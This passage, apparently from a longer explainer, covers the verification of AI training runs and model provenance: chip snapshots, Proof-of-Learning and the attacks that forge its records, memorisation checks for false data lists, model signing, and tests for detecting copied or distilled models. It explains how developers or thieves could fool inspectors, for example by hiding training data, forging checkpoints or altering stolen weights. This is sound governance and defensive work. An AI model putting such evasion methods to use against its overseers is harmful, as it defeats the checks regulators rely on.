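| Projected model with 280 billion weights | 9.9 × 10^24 | 7 | 771 |
| Projected model with 1 trillion weights | 1.3 × 10^26 | Too few chips for the run | 60 |

Shavit estimated that about 232 inspectors could watch 10 million chips worldwide for training runs of 10^25 operations or more, if each inspector checked 1,000 chips a year. The International Atomic Energy Agency, which monitors nuclear sites, had 280 inspectors in 2021.

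Shavit did not build or test the system. Many chips already in use lack the security features it needs, and the chipmaker would have to refuse to sign any firmware that didn't save snapshots. The same chips also do other work, such as climate modelling, and Shavit knew of no simple way to distinguish this work from AI training. Some chips would therefore need an exemption, which a dishonest owner could abuse in the same way as BIS's exemption for recommenders.

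The last step, checking that a transcript is genuine, is also unsolved. A snapshot contains millions or billions of numbers, so a developer is unlikely to find a second genuine run that produces exactly the same ones. But repeating every run to check it would take too much computing power, so an inspector needs a less compute-intensive way to recognise a false transcript.

### Re-running parts of a training run

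An inspector can check a training run with the least computation by repeating only a few pieces of it. For example, a model might have a single weight that starts at 10, and a training rule that moves it a tenth of the way towards each new example. If the examples are 20 and then 0, the weight goes from 10 to 11 and then to 9.9. An inspector who starts from 10 and repeats both steps will also get 9.9. If the developer falsely said that 0 came before 20, the inspector will get 9 and then 10.1 instead of 9.9.

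*Proof-of-Learning* (Jia, Yaghini and colleagues, 2021) describes a way to settle who trained a model. The developer saves checkpoints at regular intervals during training, along with a list of the data used between them and a signature or hash of that data. The developer then encrypts the record so that only the inspector can read it, signs it and publishes it with a date. A thief who has only the final weights would have to invent the earlier checkpoints. In a dispute, the inspector re-runs the parts of training in which the weights changed most, because invented checkpoints are likely to contain large jumps.

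Developers usually save checkpoints anyway, in case a computer fails, but they may not want to keep them all. If a model has a trillion weights of one byte each, 100 checkpoints take up 100 terabytes. Keeping only every other one frees 50 terabytes but doubles the length of each stretch of training that the inspector has to re-run.

Jia and colleagues reported that forging a record took at least as much work as honest training. A year later, *Proof-of-Learning is Currently More Broken Than You Think* (Fang, Jia and colleagues, 2022) showed that someone with the final weights could use less computing than the original run to forge a record that passed the check.

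This is difficult partly because AI chips give slightly different results each time they repeat a calculation. In the example above, an honest re-run might give 9.9001 instead of 9.9, so the inspector has to allow some error. A strict limit will reject honest developers, but a loose one makes forgery easier. Fang and colleagues found no way to choose the best limit, because nobody knows precisely how these differences build up during training. They concluded that proving such a check secure would require a better theory of how training works. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024) still listed an attack-resistant version of the check as an open problem.

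### Catching a false list of training data

A developer that lies to a regulator is better equipped to forge a training record than someone who stole the model, because it trained the model and has the true record. It wants to leave something out, such as text about writing software for cyberattacks, and may be willing to spend more on the forgery than it spent on training. *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud, 2023) combines re-running training with two other checks.

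One check prevents the developer from choosing convenient starting weights or a convenient data order. The developer hashes every item in the dataset and combines the hashes with a random number into a single value. A public formula turns this value into the starting weights and the order of the training data. If the developer later removes one item from the declared dataset, the formula gives a completely different order, which won't match the checkpoints.

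The other check relies on memorisation. Just after a model trains on a piece of text, it predicts that text unusually well:

memorisation = average error on unseen text − error on this text

Suppose the average error on unseen text is 3.0. Before the model trains on a particular page, its error on that page is also about 3.0, so memorisation is about zero. At the next checkpoint after it trains on the page, the error might be 2.7 and memorisation 0.3. Memorisation then fades. An inspector can calculate memorisation for a sample of the declared pages and check whether it peaks at the first checkpoint after the model is said to have trained on each one.

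Choi and colleagues trained a 124-million-weight version of GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, on about 8.8 billion tokens of web text. They saved a checkpoint every 1,000 steps for 18,000 steps, then simulated four kinds of false record.

| False record | What exposed it |
|---|---|
| The developer joins two different runs together | A jump in the weights, and no memory of the data from before the join |
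| The developer invents checkpoints between two real ones | No peak in memorisation at the invented checkpoints |
| The developer hides extra data used in one stretch | A jump in the weights, and a mismatch when the inspector re-ran that stretch |
| The developer lists data that the model never saw | Too few of the listed items showed memorisation |

The researchers detected missing data even when the developer had skipped only 5 percent of a stretch. But memorisation tests could not expose hidden extra data, because an inspector can't test for pages that aren't on the list. The inspector has to notice the jump in the weights or happen to re-run the right stretch. If the developer added data to only one of the 18 stretches, an inspector who re-ran three at random would have a 17 percent chance of picking it and would use about 17 percent of the original training compute.

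The two new checks use far less compute, about 1.3 percent of the original run's when the inspector samples 1 percent of the data. For the year-long run on 750 chips, that would still be about 1.2 × 10^23 operations, or roughly two-fifths of the compute used to train GPT-3.

The experiments are encouraging but small. The researchers also examined published Pythia models with up to a billion weights, a thousandth the size of a trillion-weight model. Memorisation became clearer as models grew, but seemed weaker near the end of training. Choi and colleagues warn that a developer might defeat the checks by combining several tricks. They also warn that the method misses small additions of data. It therefore can't detect copyright violations or hidden backdoors, which make a model misbehave when it receives a secret signal.

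The method also doesn't work for reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from the results of its own attempts. A developer can't commit to this data in advance because the model produces it during training. Developers now use reinforcement learning heavily in the later stages of training, so a record that covered only the text used earlier would leave out much of what gives a model its abilities.

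An inspector would need the developer's data, weights and code, which few companies would hand over, least of all to a foreign government. Shavit suggests using a small offline data centre that both sides trust. The developer would first give the inspector only hashes of these files, then load the files into the data centre and let the inspector run the tests there without taking any of them away. Anyone who secretly controlled the data centre could steal the models of every company that used it, so its builders would have to protect it at least as well as the companies protect their own data centres.

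### Signing a model's files

Somebody who downloads a finished model usually only wants to know whether the files are the ones the developer released. Software companies have signed their programs for years so that users can check this. In April 2025 the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), an industry group, released version 1.0 of a tool that does the same for models. It can use a company's own long-term key or Sigstore, a free signing service.

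Suppose a hypothetical developer called Maple publishes a model in four files, three of weights and one of settings. With Sigstore, the process works like this:

1. Maple's software calculates a hash of each file.
2. It puts the four names and hashes in a list, called a manifest.
3. A Maple engineer logs in. Sigstore checks the login and issues a certificate linking a new signing key to Maple's account for a few minutes.
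4. The software signs the manifest and throws away the secret key.
5. Sigstore enters the signature in a public transparency log.
6. A customer downloads the model and hashes the files again. The customer's software compares the results with the manifest, then checks the signature, the account name and the proof that the signature is in the log.

Signing one manifest, instead of each file separately, stops an attacker from combining Maple's new weights with an old settings file. A computer that hashes a gigabyte a second can check a terabyte in about 17 minutes.

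Because the key is short-lived, a thief would gain little by stealing it. Someone who takes over Maple's account can still sign a false model, but Maple can find the signature in the log, just as a bank can find a false certificate for its website, and warn its customers.

The customer also has to know which account should have signed. An impostor can open an account called Mapel and use it to sign a malicious model, and the signature will be valid. An attacker can also offer an old release in which Maple has since found a serious fault. Maple's signature on that release is still genuine, so the customer needs a current list of withdrawn versions. Maple itself may also sign a model that contains a backdoor, deliberately or because somebody tampered with the training data.

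Nvidia began signing the models in its catalogue in 2025, but signing is voluntary, so a customer who downloads an unsigned model from elsewhere can't conclude that something is wrong with it. Signing would be a much stronger safeguard if the programs that load models refused unsigned ones by default, as browsers refuse certificates without log receipts. However, this would inconvenience the many people who share experimental models.

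### Ingredients and parent models

A developer like Maple can add a bill of materials, which is a list of components, to record how it made the model. The signature on the files doesn't include that information. Software companies already use bills of materials to find which of their products contain a faulty piece of code. The two main formats, SPDX and CycloneDX, now have entries for AI models and datasets.

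Developers often fine-tune somebody else's model, which means training it further on a smaller dataset. Suppose Oak fine-tunes Maple's model for medical questions, and Pine rounds Oak's weights so the model fits on a cheaper computer. Each company signs a record.

| Model | Maker | Declared parent | Declared data |
|---|---|---|---|
| M1 | Maple | None | Hash of a collection of web pages and books |
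| M2 | Oak | Hash of M1 | Hash of a collection of medical articles |
| M3 | Pine | Hash of M2 | None |

The result resembles a nested drug pedigree, but it grows more slowly because each record contains only its parent's hash. If Maple discovers a backdoor in M1, a hospital that uses M3 can trace the records back to M1 and learn that its model may be affected. A manufacturer can recall a batch of medicine in much the same way.

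A customer can sometimes check a link in this chain. Rounding follows fixed rules, so anyone with M2 and Pine's settings can repeat it and see whether the result has the same hash as M3. Fine-tuning is harder to verify. Oak could have started from a stolen model and signed a record naming M1 as the parent. The hash of the medical articles commits Oak to a particular collection but doesn't show that Oak trained on it. A publisher also can't search the record for its own articles, because the contents can't be read from the hash.

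Proof-of-learning could in principle establish the missing link. Jia and colleagues point out that a thief could train a stolen model for a few more steps, record those steps honestly and claim that the stolen weights were a lucky starting point. They would therefore also require a proof for each parent model, going back to one that began from random weights. Each added proof makes an honest chain more likely to fail. If an honest proof has a 95 percent chance of passing, independently of the others, a chain of four passes only 81 percent of the time. Forgers can also defeat the original check, so a long chain may contain several points open to forgery.

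### Thirteen minutes for a terabyte

None of these records follows a model from owner to owner as a drug pedigree follows a bottle. A model with a trillion weights, stored at one byte each, takes up one terabyte, or 8 × 10^12 bits. Over a connection that carries 10 gigabits a second, copying it takes:

8 × 10^12 ÷ 10^10 = 800 seconds

That is a little over 13 minutes. The original stays where it was, with the same hash and a valid signature, and its log entry also remains.

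A duplicated serial number can expose a fake medicine, but if two data centres each have a file with M1's hash, both files are genuine. The register can list only one of them as permitted, but examining that copy won't reveal the other. Inspectors also can't count copies as they can count chips, because no factory limits how many exist. Shavit accepts that once somebody has trained a model, others can copy its weights undetectably and run them on consumer hardware, and treats preventing this as a separate problem.

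A developer with secret weights can at least slow down copying to give its security staff time to notice. If it limits the outgoing connection to 10 megabits a second, a thief needs more than nine days to send a terabyte. The developer can also keep the weights encrypted and release the key only to chips that pass attestation, so a stolen file is useless without the key. These measures fail if an employee copies the decrypted weights onto a portable drive or somebody extracts the key from a chip. They don't protect published models, which anyone can download.

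A foreign customer can also rent chips in a Malaysian data centre, train a model on them and download the weights, without the chips ever moving. BIS no longer controls exports of weights, so it is trying to control the computing used to train models, which at least runs on chips that someone can count.

### Recognising an altered copy

A thief can change a model's hash without noticeably changing its answers, for example by rounding a weight from 0.7312 to 0.73. A website that blocked the hashes of stolen models would stop only thieves who hadn't altered the file.

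The simplest statistical test of resemblance between two models is to compare their weights number by number, which requires access to both sets. Two models that began from different random weights should show almost no correlation between corresponding weights, while a lightly fine-tuned copy will stay close to its parent. Rounding the weights has little effect on this test. However, a thief can reorder the units inside the network and adjust their connections to match, without changing any of the model's answers. The investigator then has to work out the new order before comparing the weights.

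In a related test, Jia and colleagues check whether the starting weights of a declared run have the statistical pattern that the developer's random method should produce. This can expose someone who began with another company's trained model. But Choi and colleagues note that an attacker can pass such checks with starting weights chosen to look random and still help with a forgery. Deriving the starting weights from a hash of the dataset is safer because the developer can't pick them freely.

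Many companies let customers use a model over the internet without giving them the weights. An investigator without the weights can only ask two models the same questions and compare their answers. Unrelated models also agree on many things, such as the capital of France, so the investigator has to measure how often unrelated models agree and look for pairs that agree unusually often.

Even a fairly accurate test can produce many false alarms when few models are copies. Suppose a website has 1,000 models, 20 of which secretly derive from M1, and the test correctly identifies 90 percent of derived models and wrongly flags 1 percent of unrelated ones. It would flag 18 of the 20 and about 10 of the other 980, so more than a third of the flagged models would be unrelated to M1. As with European pharmacy alerts, somebody has to investigate each case, for example by demanding the developer's training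 records.

Further training makes derivation harder to detect because it moves a model's weights and answers away from its parent's. In distillation, a developer collects a model's answers and trains a new model to imitate them. If the new model starts from random weights, comparing its weights with the original's should reveal no connection. Its answers may still resemble the original's, but so may those of an independent model trained on the same public text. A record of the questions a customer sent to the original model may therefore be better evidence of distillation than a comparison of the two models.

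### What a model's pedigree can establish

The table lists what signed records can and cannot show about a model, assuming the keys and the log are sound.

| Question | What the records can show | What they leave open |
|---|---|---|
| Who released this file? | The account or key that signed it | Whether that person trained the model or had the right to release it |
| Has anyone altered it? | Whether every file matches the signed manifest | Whether the model was already faulty when somebody signed it |
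| What did it come from? | The parent and data that the maker declared | Whether the list is true and complete |
| How much computing did it take? | An estimate from the chips, their speed and the time | Whether the developer left out a run or used other chips |
| Who has it now? | The people whom the developer knowingly gave it to | Whether anyone else has a copy |

The last gap matters most if a government orders a company to destroy a dangerous model. Inspectors can watch someone destroy a bottle of medicine and then mark its serial number as used. They can also watch a developer wipe every disk in a data centre and check that no file with the model's hash remains. But if an employee copied the weights earlier, the model still exists, and the inspectors can certify only that the disks they saw were wiped.
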